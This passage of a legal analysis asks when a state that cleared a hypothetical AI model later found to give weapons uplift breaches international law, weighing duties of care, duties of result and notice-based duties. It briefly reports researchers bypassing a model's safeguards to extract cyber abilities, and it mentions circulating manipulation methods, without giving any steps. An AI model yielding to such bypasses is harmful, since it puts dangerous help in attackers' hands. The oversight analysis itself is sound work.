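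Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, accept that due diligence is a standard within particular duties, and they find a "patchwork" of such duties across international law. They are more confident than a strict reader would be that the patchwork already covers AI. It includes both of the general duties that Gupta would apply to AI systems. The duty not to let others use one's territory against other states applies when a state knew or should have known about the activity. The duty to prevent harm across borders applies when there is a risk of harm, even if that risk is only a small chance of disaster. Coco and Dias say that neither duty is breached until harm occurs. A careless test in March would therefore not breach either duty on its own, though a dedicated treaty could provide otherwise.

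They also answer the defence that nobody can foresee what an AI system will do. In their discussion of human rights, they argue that unpredictability does not excuse inaction, because states know these systems are unpredictable and so are on notice of the risk. Gupta, by contrast, expects states to use this defence with some success. Both could be right. State A may not have been able to foresee that this particular tool would make M dangerous, but it could foresee that some new tool might, so it had reason to keep testing.

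Coco and Dias finished their chapter in July 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and wrote mainly about military systems. Some of their proposals are now out of date. For example, they suggest that states should avoid machine-learning systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and perhaps go back to older methods that programmers can check. Taken literally, this would rule out every leading model of 2026. Their proposals on impartial assessment, independent audits and review throughout a system's life are easier to apply to M and match what courts have required elsewhere.

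### What State A would have to show for model M

State B would have to prove that State A was careless, but in practice State A would also have to account for what its institute did, beginning with the quality of the March tests. They would be judged on whether they were as thorough as testers could reasonably make them in March, for a danger of this size. Thirty attempts by one tester would look inadequate if other institutes were making hundreds. Testing only the public version would also look inadequate if the company could have supplied one without safeguards. State A can say that the tool did not exist then, but if people were already connecting models to similar tools, State B will ask whether the institute tried any of those.

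Proper care also depends on whether the testing is independent of the company. In Pulp Mills, Uruguay's environment agency monitored the river at 16 sites, separately from Botnia, which had four. The equivalent for M is an institute that runs its own tests rather than just reading the company's results. Coco and Dias would have an impartial body of experts carry out the assessment. No court has yet made independent assessment a legal requirement for AI, so a state that relied partly on company data would not automatically be careless, but it would need a reason to trust the data.

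Proper care also depends on the institute's legal powers. The Seabed Disputes Chamber expected a sponsoring state to have laws and administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for making companies comply. State A goes some way towards this by requiring clearance before release. But M stayed available for eight days after the institute had confirmed the danger. If the institute spent those days persuading the company because it lacked the power to restrict a released model, State A was at fault for not passing a law granting that power long before September.

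State A may find it hardest to defend its follow-up testing. M had been on the market for five and a half months when the institute received the warning from outside. It is unclear from the case whether the institute had retested M in that time. If it had no plan to retest models as new tools appeared, State A would struggle to meet the requirement of continuous monitoring in Pulp Mills. If it retested every month and the tool was two weeks old, the problem would seem to be one that even a state with a good system might learn about from others.

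Whether a state took proper care also depends on its resources. If the institute took 27 days to confirm the report because of a queue, a wealthy government could have shortened the queue by hiring more staff. It would be hard to call State A diligent if it paid for enough staff to clear new models quickly but too few to check warnings about old ones.

### Whether care is too easy a defence

Critics say this view rewards weak testing, because a state that tests less finds fewer risks and can then plead that it did not know about them. The usual reply is that the standard is objective. A court compares what State A did with what a careful state would have done, and State A's sincere belief that M was safe does not settle the matter. A state that skips the assessment or disregards plausible signs of risk has already failed the standard. The care required also rises with the danger, as the arbitrators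 held in the Alabama award of 1872.

This is a good reply when there is a standard to judge the state against. In Pulp Mills there sometimes wasn't one. Neither the two countries' joint river commission nor Argentina had set a limit for phosphorus, so the Court used Uruguay's own limits, and the mill's waste water met the one that applied to it. Cariboni (2010) concluded in *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* that the clearest lesson of the ruling was how weak the rules protecting the river were. The rules for AI are weaker still. States have not agreed on a limit for uplift, and a state that set its own could choose a lenient one.

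The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion makes that tactic riskier. Countries set their own climate targets under the Paris Agreement, but the Court held that their discretion is limited and that they must exercise it with due diligence. A court could likewise reject an uplift threshold that a state had set conveniently high. It would then have to decide what a proper threshold is, with little agreed science to help it.

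The objection that breach is too hard to prove is more serious. In Pulp Mills, Argentina complained that Uruguay had much better access to the evidence. The Court did not accept this, partly because Argentina's scientists had collected a great deal of evidence themselves by monitoring ten sites on the river. State B has no comparable evidence about M. The company holds the records of what users asked, the institute holds the test results, and both have legitimate reasons for keeping the details of weapons tests secret. A treaty could require states to keep their test records and show them to trusted experts from other countries. Without such a term, a careless state might escape responsibility because nobody outside can find out what it did.

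Even if State B could prove what happened on 10 October, State A might call it an isolated episode, like the single high reading at the mill. The comparison is poor because a person who has learned how to complete a weapons step keeps that knowledge, and one person may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A river, by contrast, dilutes one day's high discharge, and Uruguay's permit allowed discharges to be averaged over the year.

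Under the first view, victims may also have no claim in international law for damage that a company cannot pay for, if the state that approved the company took proper care. The Seabed Disputes Chamber acknowledged this gap and suggested a trust fund to fill it, but refused to make careful states pay. Even where a state had failed to take proper care, the Chamber required proof that the failure had caused the damage. Supporters of the first view have to accept the same consequences for AI or propose a fund of their own.

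### Whether a poorer state may do less

A poorer state must still take care, though it may do less in some respects. The Seabed Disputes Chamber held that the general duty is the same for rich and poor sponsoring states. It worried that companies would otherwise set up in developing countries to get weaker supervision, creating sponsoring states "of convenience". AI companies could seek easy clearances in the same way. But the Chamber allowed that developed states may have stricter precautionary duties, and said that the standard depends on the scientific knowledge and technical capability available to the state concerned.

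The climate opinions similarly require more of states with greater means. Other states must still do what they can, since limited means are not a general exemption. Coco and Dias add that every state must at least acquire the basic government machinery it needs to meet its duties.

A small country without a secure biology laboratory could not be expected to run a large uplift trial. It could still require a developer to hand over results from an institute that had done serious testing, and arrange for someone to receive warnings. It could also decline to clear the model, so a shortage of money would not explain why it vouched for one that nobody competent had tested.

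### The verdict on State A

On the first view, State A did not breach the prohibition by clearing M if the March tests met the standard of the time. The later discovery does not change this. State A's conduct after the release is harder to defend. The state needs to show that it had a system for retesting M that was adequate for a danger this grave.

The report of 15 September, if it was at all credible, was a plausible indication of risk. Because M is a hosted model, the company could have blocked the dangerous function while the institute checked the report, and restored it if the report proved false. State A would have to explain why M stayed fully available during the check. State A is not in breach if it has a good answer, for example that the report looked unreliable and the institute tested it as fast as was safe, even though a user in State B got help with a weapon on 10 October.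 If the institute was merely busy, State A did not take proper care, and the quality of the March tests is no defence.

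## Second view: a dangerous model is a breach whatever the state believed

On the second view, a weapons-assistance prohibition is an obligation of result. State A promised that no model on the market with its clearance would give prohibited uplift. M gave such uplift to the user in State B on 10 October, so State A broke its promise, even if the March tests were careful. Under a duty of effort, State A would not be responsible for that help if it had taken enough care.

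### The case for requiring a result

If someone uses M's help to release a pathogen in State B, the same number of people die whether State A's institute was thorough or lazy. State A chose to let M onto the market and taxes the company that sells it. People in State B had no say in the clearance. Supporters of the second view think the state that took the risk should be responsible for the resulting harm.

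They also point to the wording of the weapons treaties. States that join the Biological Weapons Convention undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop or keep biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention is almost identical on this point, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear powers from helping other states get nuclear weapons "in any way". None of these bans has an exception for a state that took reasonable care. But a government can make sure its own army produces no nerve gas, so it can comply with an absolute ban. It has much less control over M's answers to strangers, so the treaties' absolute language is weaker support for an absolute duty there.

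A clearer advantage of the second view is that it makes State B's case easier to prove. Under a duty of effort, State B has to show that the institute was careless, and State A and the company hold most of the evidence. Under a duty of result, State B has to show only that M gives prohibited help, which its own experts can test by using M. This gets harder after 20 October, when they would need the company to restore their access.

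### Responsibility without fault

In its commentary to Article 2, the International Law Commission explains that responsibility can be "subjective" or "objective". It is subjective when a breach depends on what officials intended or knew. Genocide is the Commission's example, because it requires an intent to destroy a group. Responsibility is objective when it doesn't matter whether officials were aware of what they were doing.

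A breach does not always require damage either. If a treaty obliges states to enact a uniform law, a state that fails to enact it is in breach at once, and no other state has to show a loss. A weapons-assistance prohibition could work the same way, putting State A in breach while M was available, even if nobody had yet asked M for help with a weapon.

Supporters of the second view rely especially on the Commission's statement in the commentary that, where the primary rule has no mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention". They argue that if the prohibition does not mention knowledge, State A's belief that M was safe is irrelevant.

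This reads too much into the sentence, which concerns the intention to do harm. State A's defence is that it did everything the duty required, and good intentions are only part of that. The Commission also wrote that the Articles contain no general rule, and no presumption, on whether a breach requires fault, negligence or a lack of due diligence. Objective responsibility is therefore possible but not the default, and the Commission leaned against it for duties to prevent something, which it said usually require best efforts, "without warranting that the event will not occur".

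### How the Commission tried to sort obligations and gave up

The Commission once planned to include the distinction between conduct and result in the Articles. James Crawford, the Australian lawyer who led the final drafting, writes in his introduction to the finished text that state responsibility was one of the fourteen topics the Commission selected after the UN General Assembly set it up in 1948. In the 1970s, the Italian jurist Roberto Ago led the work as special rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts on a topic.

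*Sixth report on State responsibility* (Ago, 1977) proposed one article on duties to follow "a specific course of conduct" and another on duties to achieve "a particular result". The International Law Commission (1977) adopted both the same year, as draft Articles 20 and 21. By its *1477th meeting* (1978), members were debating a draft Article 23, on duties to prevent a given event.

Ago had taken the terms from civil law, particularly French law, where a duty of result is stricter than a duty of effort. He instead distinguished the two obligations by whether the rule specified the means. Under his definitions, a treaty that required State A to run a named test on every model would impose an obligation of conduct, and one that required only that no dangerous model reach the public would impose an obligation of result.

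This reversed the original meaning. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2574th meeting* (1999), Awn Al-Khasawneh, a Jordanian member, explained that obligations of conduct had become the more demanding kind, and that duties of prevention, which are duties of effort in the great majority of cases, had ended up among the obligations of result. A week earlier, his German colleague Bruno Simma had remarked that the reversal had gone unnoticed for many years (*Summary record of the 2571st meeting*, 1999). So a lawyer who finds "obligation of result" in a Commission document from Ago's time should check which meaning it has before citing it against State A.

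Two French scholars had criticised the scheme on broader grounds. Jean Combacau argued in 1981 that a distinction taken from domestic contract law was neither clear nor very significant between states, and that international law needed its own theory of obligations. Pierre-Marie Dupuy (1999), in *Reviewing the difficulties of codification*, called Ago's classification "too rigid and too approximate". He suggested speaking of obligations to "endeavour" and to "achieve". This would have restored the older meaning, and he thought it would also make it easier to determine when a breach begins.

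Crawford, who had become special rapporteur by then, wanted to delete the three articles. He thought the French government had made the best case for this, which was that the articles classified primary rules and had no place in a text about secondary ones. He added that they had never been cited in case law, although one judge of the International Court of Justice had mentioned them in a dissent. A significant minority of members wanted to keep the distinction in some form, partly because it can help establish when a breach occurred.

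The final text of 2001 does not contain this distinction. Article 12 provides that a state breaches an obligation when its act does not conform to what the obligation requires, whatever the obligation's "origin or character". The International Law Commission noted in the commentary that the distinction may help determine when a breach occurred but has no specific consequences under the Articles.

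The commentary illustrates the point with a case from the European Court of Human Rights, *Colozza v. Italy* (1985). An Italian court had sentenced a man to six years in prison after a trial he did not know about. The European judges treated the right to a fair trial as an obligation of result, but before finding a breach they examined what more Italy could have done to make the right effective. Even if State A's lawyers lost the argument over how to classify its obligation, they could still cite *Colozza* to try to get the March tests considered.

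After the deletion, the Articles support neither State B's claim of a duty of result nor State A's claim of a duty of effort. The British lawyer Ian Brownlie also warned against applying the distinction afterwards to treaties whose negotiators did not have it in mind. His warning reasonably applies to any attempt to sort the weapons treaties of 1968, 1972 and 1993 into one category or the other to judge an AI model.

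### Duties to protect life

Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, thought effort was not enough where life is at stake. He objected that most writing on obligations of conduct and result is theoretical and neglects cases where someone suddenly suffers irreparable harm, such as death. In his view, a state must both act diligently and achieve the required result, and it cannot fulfil its duty by passing laws that turn out to be insufficient. He argued that otherwise the law would not really be compulsory, and those responsible could go unpunished.

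The argument suits weapons of mass destruction, since compensation cannot restore the dead. But Cançado Trindade's example is a death caused by a state's lack of diligence, and a court that required only proper effort would also find a breach in that case. Applying his argument to a careful State A means extending it to a death that happened despite diligence. States also owe human rights duties mainly to people under their own jurisdiction, and the victims in State B are not under State A's.

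Human rights courts do not always require states to achieve a result either. In a 1988 case from Austria, the European Court held that governments must take reasonable measures to protect demonstrators but cannot guarantee that a demonstration will be peaceful. Because death is irreversible, there is good reason to require a great deal of State A, but a stringent duty of care would also do so.

### When the breach begins and ends

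The date of a breach depends on which result State A promised. Suppose it promised that no model with prohibited uplift would be available to the public with its clearance. Clearing M on 1 March would then not be a breach, even if M was already dangerous, because the public could not use M until 1 April.

The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about Czechoslovakia's plan to divert the Danube. Work began in November 1991, but the Court found no breach until the country dammed the river in October 1992, because it could have abandoned the works before then. The company could likewise have decided in March not to release M.

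Article 14 separates completed breaches from continuing ones. A completed breach occurs at the moment of the act, even if its effects last. A *continuing breach* lasts for as long as the act goes on and remains contrary to the obligation. One of the Commission's examples is a state that keeps in force a law that conflicts with a treaty. A clearance is similar because it is an official permission that stands until the institute withdraws it. This also helps State B attribute the breach to State A because, although the company released M, State A kept the clearance in force every day that M was on the market.

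The dates below assume a continuing breach and depend heavily on facts that the two states may dispute. Model M belongs in the second row, and the date given for the tool is invented.

| Assumed facts | Breach begins | Breach ends |
|---|---|---|
| Latent danger: M could give the help from the start | 1 April, on release | 20 October |
| Later-arising danger: the tool came out on 1 September | 1 September | 20 October |
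| Latent danger, but the prohibition bound State A only from 1 June | 1 June | 20 October |

If the danger was latent, State A would have been in breach for 202 days, including the first 167, before it had received any warning. Critics find this absurd. Supporters answer that the public was exposed to the danger for all 202 days.

The third row follows from Article 13, which protects State A only for the period before the obligation bound it. Conduct that began earlier can become a continuing breach once the obligation takes effect. In *Papamichalopoulos v. Greece*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted a claim over land that the Greek authorities had taken some eight years before Greece recognised the Court's competence, because the owners were still being deprived of the land. An old clearance would therefore not protect a government that joined an AI treaty, and the government would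 have to review the models it had already cleared.

A danger that arises later is harder to date. The relevant day could be when the tool came out, when someone first connected it to M, or when ordinary users could do so. Under a rule about what is available to the public, it would be the first day on which a user could have obtained the help. State B might have to work out that date from the tool's release history.

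The breach ended when access to M ended on 20 October, although the user in State B still knew how to complete the weapons step. The Commission compares such lasting effects to the suffering that continues after torture has stopped. They increase the compensation a state may owe but do not prolong the breach. Withdrawing M also does not undo the breach. Ago's draft Article 21 had seemed to let a state cure some breaches by its later conduct, and Crawford called that unacceptable.

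An open-weight model would be a harder case, because nobody could end access to it. If State A's breach lasted as long as copies were in circulation, it might last for ever, however hard State A tried to stop it. According to the commentary, when a state fails in a duty to keep certain information from being published, the breach does not necessarily continue, because publication may defeat the whole point of the duty. The release of a dangerous open-weight model could similarly count as a completed breach with permanent effects. State A would then not be in breach for ever, but State B could not demand a recall.

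### Missed deadlines for destroying chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains an obligation of result that some states failed to meet. It required states that possessed chemical weapons to destroy them by April 2007 and allowed extensions of up to five years. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. Both missed the extended deadline of 29 April 2012, as did Libya. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, more than eleven years late.

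The United States had made a serious effort, destroying about 90 per cent of its stockpile by the deadline. Much of the delay came from disputes over how to destroy the rest safely near American towns. But the treaty sets a date and makes no exception for effort, so on a plain reading the three states had not done what they promised. The member states imposed no penalty. In December 2011, when it was clear that the three would be late, the members voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let them finish as soon as possible, subject to closer reporting and site visits.

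This gives the second view some support. The deadline put steady pressure on the late states, which kept reporting how far behind they were, and the mild response gave them little reason to hide it. But the comparison is limited, because inspectors can weigh mustard gas and watch it burn, while there is no equally simple check for uplift. The three governments also knew years in advance that they would be late, whereas State A learned of its problem from an outside report.

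### Satellites and payment without a breach

Space law does more to protect victims, but it makes a state liable without finding that it broke the law. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim's government does not have to prove carelessness. The rule also covers a state when a private company launches a satellite from its territory, which makes it an attractive template for State A and M. The Convention does require fault for damage to another state's object in space.

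In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars finding and removing the debris, and claimed about 6 million under the Convention and general principles of international law. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million in full settlement, without admitting liability. The Convention thus gave Canada a strong basis for negotiation, but no court has confirmed how its rules apply to such a case.

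Cosmos 954 is not a precedent for the second view, because launching a satellite is lawful. The Convention makes a state pay for damage caused by a lawful activity, and the state commits a breach only if it refuses to pay. The International Law Commission makes the same distinction in its general commentary, which treats a duty to compensate for lawful conduct as a primary rule.

A duty to pay for damage even without a breach weakens one of the second view's main arguments, that victims should not bear a loss they did nothing to cause. It would cover that loss without making a careful State A a lawbreaker, and governments might find such a treaty easier to sign. But State A could pay for the damage and leave M on the market unless another obligation required it to act.

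### Whether a state could comply

Critics object that State A could never prove it was complying, because no test can prove the absence of uplift. State A does not have to prove this, because State B has to prove the breach. But a government also wants to know in advance how to stay within the law, and under a pure duty of result the only sure way would be to clear no models.

Supporters reply that negotiators can define the result as a measured threshold. A treaty might, for example, ban any model that makes novices more than twice as likely to complete an agreed set of harmless laboratory tasks as novices who have only the internet. Even this threshold would be hard to apply, because the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too imprecise to establish or rule out a doubling in the success rate.

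The negotiators would also have to decide whether the threshold applies to the model's measured effect or its real effect. If an official measurement counts, State A knows on the day of clearance whether it complies. But then a latent danger that the measurement missed is not a breach, and the second view no longer covers the case where it differs most from the first. If the real effect counts, State A is responsible for a danger that everyone missed, and it cannot know whether it complies. A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring new measurements whenever important tools appear and making it a breach to leave a model available once it is over the threshold. That would be workable, though it comes close to a duty to keep testing.

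Critics also fear that states would stop retesting released models, because finding a latent danger in M would prove that State A had been in breach since April. Supporters answer that remedies can be mild, as they were for the late destruction of chemical weapons, and that a treaty could set lighter consequences for a state that reports its own failures. Outsiders can also find the danger, as someone did with M.

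Mild remedies would probably encourage more testing, but they are hard to reconcile with the argument from the victim's loss. If State B gets only a declaration that State A broke the rule, the victims are no better off than they would be under a duty of effort. A treaty could combine lenient treatment for the state with a fund that pays the victims, but then their protection would come from the fund rather than the finding of breach.

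### State A under a duty of result

On the second view, State A broke the prohibition, however good the March tests were. M became dangerous because of the new tool, so the breach began when users could first combine the two, and it lasted until 20 October. The user in State B got help during that time, so State B does not have to argue about whether a careful institute would have needed ten days or thirty to confirm the report.

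State A could still dispute whether the help reached the prohibited level and how much of it came from M rather than the tool, or invoke one of the general excuses under international law. Its best argument is that the prohibition does not require a result. State A would probably lose that argument if the treaty made each state answerable for ensuring that no AI system substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction, though it could cite the Seabed Disputes Chamber's softer reading of "ensure". If the treaty instead required states to take measures against such systems, State A would again have to defend its effort.

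## Third view: the breach begins when the state should have known and does not act

On the third view, State A breaks the prohibition if it does nothing or takes too long to act after *notice*, the moment when it learned, or should have learned, that M was dangerous. An honest clearance protects State A until then, even though M was on the market.

This view avoids the oddest result of the second view, a breach that can last for months before anyone warns the state. A government cannot respond to a danger it has no way of knowing about. Once State A knows, it is far better able than State B to end the danger, because M is a hosted model and State A can give orders to the company that runs it. People in State B cannot switch M off, so they depend on State A to act on a warning.

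Like the first view, the third requires the state to make an effort, not to succeed. The two differ most over careless testing. Under the first view, a treaty could make a careless clearance a breach in itself, whereas under the third, careless tests in March matter only if proper tests would have found the danger. If they would have, State A should have known from March, and its honesty is no defence. In M's actual case, State A cannot have had notice of the danger until the new tool came out.

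The idea that a state is responsible for failing to act on a private crime is older than the United Nations. In 1923, assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking the border between Greece and Albania. According to the International Law Commission's *State responsibility*, jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it or to catch the criminal.

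### Srebrenica and the duty to act on a serious risk

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces massacred the Muslim men of Srebrenica. Bosnia argued that Serbia shared responsibility because its government had close political, military and financial links with those forces. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice (2007) found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide. It did not find Serbia complicit in the genocide, because the evidence did not show that Serbia's authorities knew for certain that genocide was imminent.

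That duty requires much less knowledge. It arises when a state "learns of, or should normally have learned of, the existence of a serious risk". The judges thought the Belgrade authorities could hardly have missed the risk. Carl Bildt, the European Union's negotiator, had visited President Slobodan Milošević on 14 July 1995, expressed serious concern and pressed him to get the Red Cross and the UN refugee agency access to the victims. Milošević also knew how deep the hatred in the region was. Serbia could not show that it had done anything in response.

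A state with notice has to use all the means reasonably available to it. Those means depend on its influence over the people who pose the danger, which depends on distance, political and other links, and what international law allows the state to do. Serbia, for example, had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other state did. State A has no influence over the user in State B, but it has a great deal over the company whose model helped that user.

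The Court also held that a state cannot excuse its inaction by proving that its efforts would have failed, since several states acting together might have succeeded. So State A could not escape responsibility by showing that the user would have got the same help from another company's model, though this might reduce what it owes.

### Tehran and the failure to use available means

On 4 November 1979 militants stormed the United States embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The attack lasted about three hours, and no police officer or official tried to stop it. In *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), usually called the Tehran Hostages case, the International Court of Justice found that the militants were not acting for Iran when they attacked. Ayatollah Khomeini had urged students to expand their attacks on the United States, but the judges considered this too general to count as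 an order to seize the embassy.

Iran was still responsible, from the first day, for its own failure to protect the embassy. The Court found that the Iranian authorities knew what the law required of them, knew from the embassy's calls for help that they had to act urgently, had the means to act, and completely failed to do so.

The evidence that Iran had the means to act came largely from its own record. When armed men attacked the same embassy in February 1979, the government sent Revolutionary Guards, who quickly freed the ambassador. Three days before the November attack, police protected the building from a large crowd. A court could look at State A's record in the same way. If the institute had once restricted another company's model two days after a similar warning, State A would find it hard to explain why it left M untouched for weeks.

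The Court held that Iran still had a duty to act once the militants were inside, and had to make every effort, at once, to end the occupation. Similarly, State A still had to act quickly after M helped a user on 10 October, because M could still help the next user.

Serbia and Iran did nothing, or nothing they could prove, and the Court said Iran's failure went beyond mere negligence. State A, however, investigated and ended access to M after 35 days. The two judgments support a duty to act once a state has notice, but give little guidance on how slow a response can be before it becomes a breach.

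### Article 14(3): the event has to happen

Under Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that must prevent a given event commits the breach when the event occurs, and the breach lasts for as long as the event continues and remains contrary to the obligation. The third view is often stated as a simpler rule, under which the breach begins when a state with notice fails to act.

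The Court applied this rule to Srebrenica. Serbia's duty to act began when it had notice of the risk, but its breach began only with the genocide. If no genocide had occurred, Serbia would not have breached the duty, even if it had done nothing. Similarly, a lifeguard who sees a swimmer in trouble and keeps reading has a duty to act from that moment. On the logic of Article 14(3), she breaches that duty only if and when the swimmer drowns.

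Whether and when State A is in breach therefore depends mostly on which event the prohibition requires it to prevent. If the event is an attack with a weapon that AI helped to make, State A is not in breach, because nobody is known to have carried one out. If the event is the help itself, the breach occurred on 10 October, provided that State A had notice by then and had not done enough. If the event is the presence of a dangerous model on the market, that event was already under way when the report arrived, and State A was in breach as soon as it failed to use the means it had to end it.

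The choice also affects how long the breach lasts. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, about fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States, the breach continued for as long as the pollution did. M's continued availability resembles that ongoing pollution, whereas a single answer to a user is over on the day M gives it.

Negotiators could avoid the problem by requiring states to restrict a model promptly once they know, or should know, of a serious risk. A state that failed to do so would then be in breach even if the model had not helped anyone. This seems the better rule for weapons that can kill thousands of people, because otherwise a government that ignored a warning and was lucky would have done nothing wrong. But it would be a new rule, and *Bosnia v. Serbia* would support only the part about notice.

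### What should count as notice

The test in *Bosnia v. Serbia* is awareness of a serious risk, not certainty. By analogy, State A cannot claim that it had no notice until the institute confirmed the report on 12 October. Deciding which kinds of information show a serious risk is harder.

An outside report gives stronger notice the easier it is to check. If the report of 15 September named the tool and included the requests and M's answers, the institute could have rerun the requests and had a fair idea within a day or two of whether to worry. An anonymous claim that M "can help with weapons" would give very little notice, though it might justify asking the sender a few questions.

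An incident notice from the company deserves more weight, because the company can see what users asked and what M replied. The company is a private body, so its knowledge is not automatically attributed to State A. But once it has told an official, State A can hardly argue that the message went to the wrong office. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, a state cannot avoid responsibility by dividing itself into separate agencies. That rule is about conduct, but it would make little sense not to apply it to knowledge too.

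Warnings from foreign governments are harder to assess because they may rest on intelligence that the sender will not share, and a rival might exaggerate a risk to hurt a successful company. But Bildt did not have to prove to Milošević that a genocide was coming. If State B had warned State A about M without giving details, State A should at least have asked for them and tested the weapons step in question.

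The US government has already acted on early warnings about an AI model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it announced that the US government had issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals from the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The directive reportedly followed warnings that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and obtained cyber abilities it was not supposed to provide. To comply, Anthropic suspended access for all customers. It conceded that users could get round Fable's safeguards, but disagreed with the order and argued that they were much more effective than those of any earlier model.

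State B could cite this episode to show that a government can restrict a hosted model within days. But it does not show that State A had a legal duty to act that quickly, because the United States was applying its own export rules and was not bound by a prohibition on weapons assistance. State A could cite the same episode to show how disruptive a quick restriction can be, since every customer lost access to the model over a danger that its maker disputed.

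If the institute never tried a published method and nobody told the government about it, the state's knowledge can only be constructive. Nuno Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argues that states cannot easily call an attack on an AI system unforeseeable if specialists have documented the technique well. He would make an exception for highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation. Marques writes about cyber tools that states deploy themselves, so his argument applies to State A only by analogy, but his distinction is sensible. Nobody would expect the institute to have tried a method posted the day before, but it should normally have learned of one that had circulated among testers for three months and worked on models like M.

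### Proving what a government knew

The government's knowledge is hard to prove when its evaluations are secret. In the leading authority, *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice had to decide what Albania knew about mines in its own waters. Two British destroyers, *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines there on 22 October 1946. Britain put the toll at 44 dead and 42 injured. The Court never established who had laid the mines.

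Britain argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The judges held that Albania's control of the waters where the mines lay did not by itself prove that Albania knew or ought to have known about them, and did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. By the same reasoning, State B cannot establish notice simply by pointing out that M ran on computers in State A and that State A's institute monitored it.

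The Court did let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because a state's exclusive control of its territory often prevents a foreign victim from getting direct proof. A state in Albania's position also cannot just reply that it knows nothing, and may have to explain, "up to a certain point", how it used the means it had to find out. But the inferences against it must leave no room for reasonable doubt.

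The Court concluded from Albania's behaviour and the geography that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Albania had watched the channel closely since May 1946 and had fired in the direction of British cruisers. After the explosions it complained about British ships sweeping for mines, but it did not protest about the minefield or investigate who had laid it. The nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore, and naval experts calculated that laying the field would have taken at least two hours. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts had a small, blacked-out motor ship sail past an Albanian look-out post, and observers there could see and hear it.

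Independent testers could run a similar experiment with M. They would get the September version, the new tool and the outside report, and record how long they needed to find the danger. If ten competent teams each took two days, State A would struggle to argue that its institute needed 27. A court would have to allow for hindsight, because the teams would know that there was something to find. The teams would also need State A and the company to supply the September version.

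State B could also look for signs in State A's behaviour, as Britain did. For example, State A might have quietly stopped its own officials from using M in late September, or failed to investigate after the user got help. State B may have no other evidence, since even countries that do a lot of testing may not be open about it. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that US officials in June told the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. A government that stops publishing its evaluations still has the results, but other states find that harder to prove.

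Judge Krylov doubted in 1949 that circumstantial evidence was enough to hold one state responsible to another (*Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*). His doubt has more force for AI, which offers no physical evidence comparable to the Albanian coastline. Moreover, the Court in *Corfu Channel* found that Albania actually knew of the mines. If State B wants to show only that State A *should* have known, it has to rely on *Bosnia v. Serbia* for the principle and can use *Corfu Channel* mainly for the methods of proof.

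The Court found that Albania knew about the mines and held that it should have notified shipping in general and warned the approaching British vessels. If someone had laid the mines only the night before, a general notice might have been impossible, but Albania still had time to warn the ships directly, because a look-out post reported them at about 13.00 and the first explosion came almost two hours later. The Court based the duty to warn partly on "elementary considerations of humanity", so State A might owe other states a warning about M even if its treaty did not mention one.

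### Deliberate ignorance and false alarms

Under the third view, a government gains from getting notice late. It could stop testing released models, give outsiders nowhere to send reports and ask companies not to pass on bad news. Constructive knowledge, which treats a state as knowing what it should have known, is supposed to defeat this strategy.

How well this works depends on what a state "should normally" learn, and the review by Schwab and colleagues suggests that the normal standard in AI is low. If most governments never retest a released model, a state that also fails to retest can say it behaved normally. A treaty could raise the standard by requiring states to keep testing and to maintain a channel for reports. State A would then have constructive knowledge of whatever the required tests would have found. With this duty, the third view largely overlaps with the first.

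Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, proposes a more ambitious solution, in which due diligence could become a general rule for judging states' responsibility for private conduct. This is still only a proposal, but if states accepted it, State B would depend less on the wording of each treaty.

Early reports are also often wrong. A tester may mistake a confident answer for a correct one, or may not know that the same instructions are in a library book. If every report obliged State A to withdraw M, a competitor could get M off the market by sending reports of its own.

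Supporters of the third view answer that a report can require a response short of withdrawal. The state should take interim measures in proportion to the evidence and the danger. As a rough rule, it should restrict a function while it checks the report if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Here *p* is the chance that the report is right, *H* is the harm to expect during the check if the report is right and the function stays open, and *C* is the loss the restriction causes. Even if *p* is only 5 per cent, the restriction is worthwhile when *H* is more than 20 times *C*, so a report that is probably wrong can still call for action. Blocking one narrow function for a week does little harm compared with an epidemic, whereas suspending the whole model for every customer needs better evidence. No court has adopted this formula, and nobody can measure *H* precisely.

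### How the date of notice changes the result for State A

The table compares three possible dates of notice. The middle one assumes that a careful institute would have confirmed the report within ten days.

| State A has notice from | If it must prevent M from helping anyone | If it must restrict M promptly |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September, because the report was credible | In breach on 10 October, if it did too little in the 25 days before | In breach once a careful state would have set interim limits, until 20 October |
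| 25 September, because it should have confirmed the report by then | In breach on 10 October, if it did too little in the 15 days before | In breach from about 25 September until 20 October |
| 12 October, when it did confirm the report | Not in breach, unless M helped someone else before 20 October | In breach from shortly after 12 October until 20 October |

If notice came on 15 September, State A could still have met its duty by restricting the most dangerous functions at once, even if the user then found another way. But the timeline records no such measure, and the duty does not allow a state to wait for certainty before doing anything. State B could then claim for the help given on 10 October under either version of the rule.

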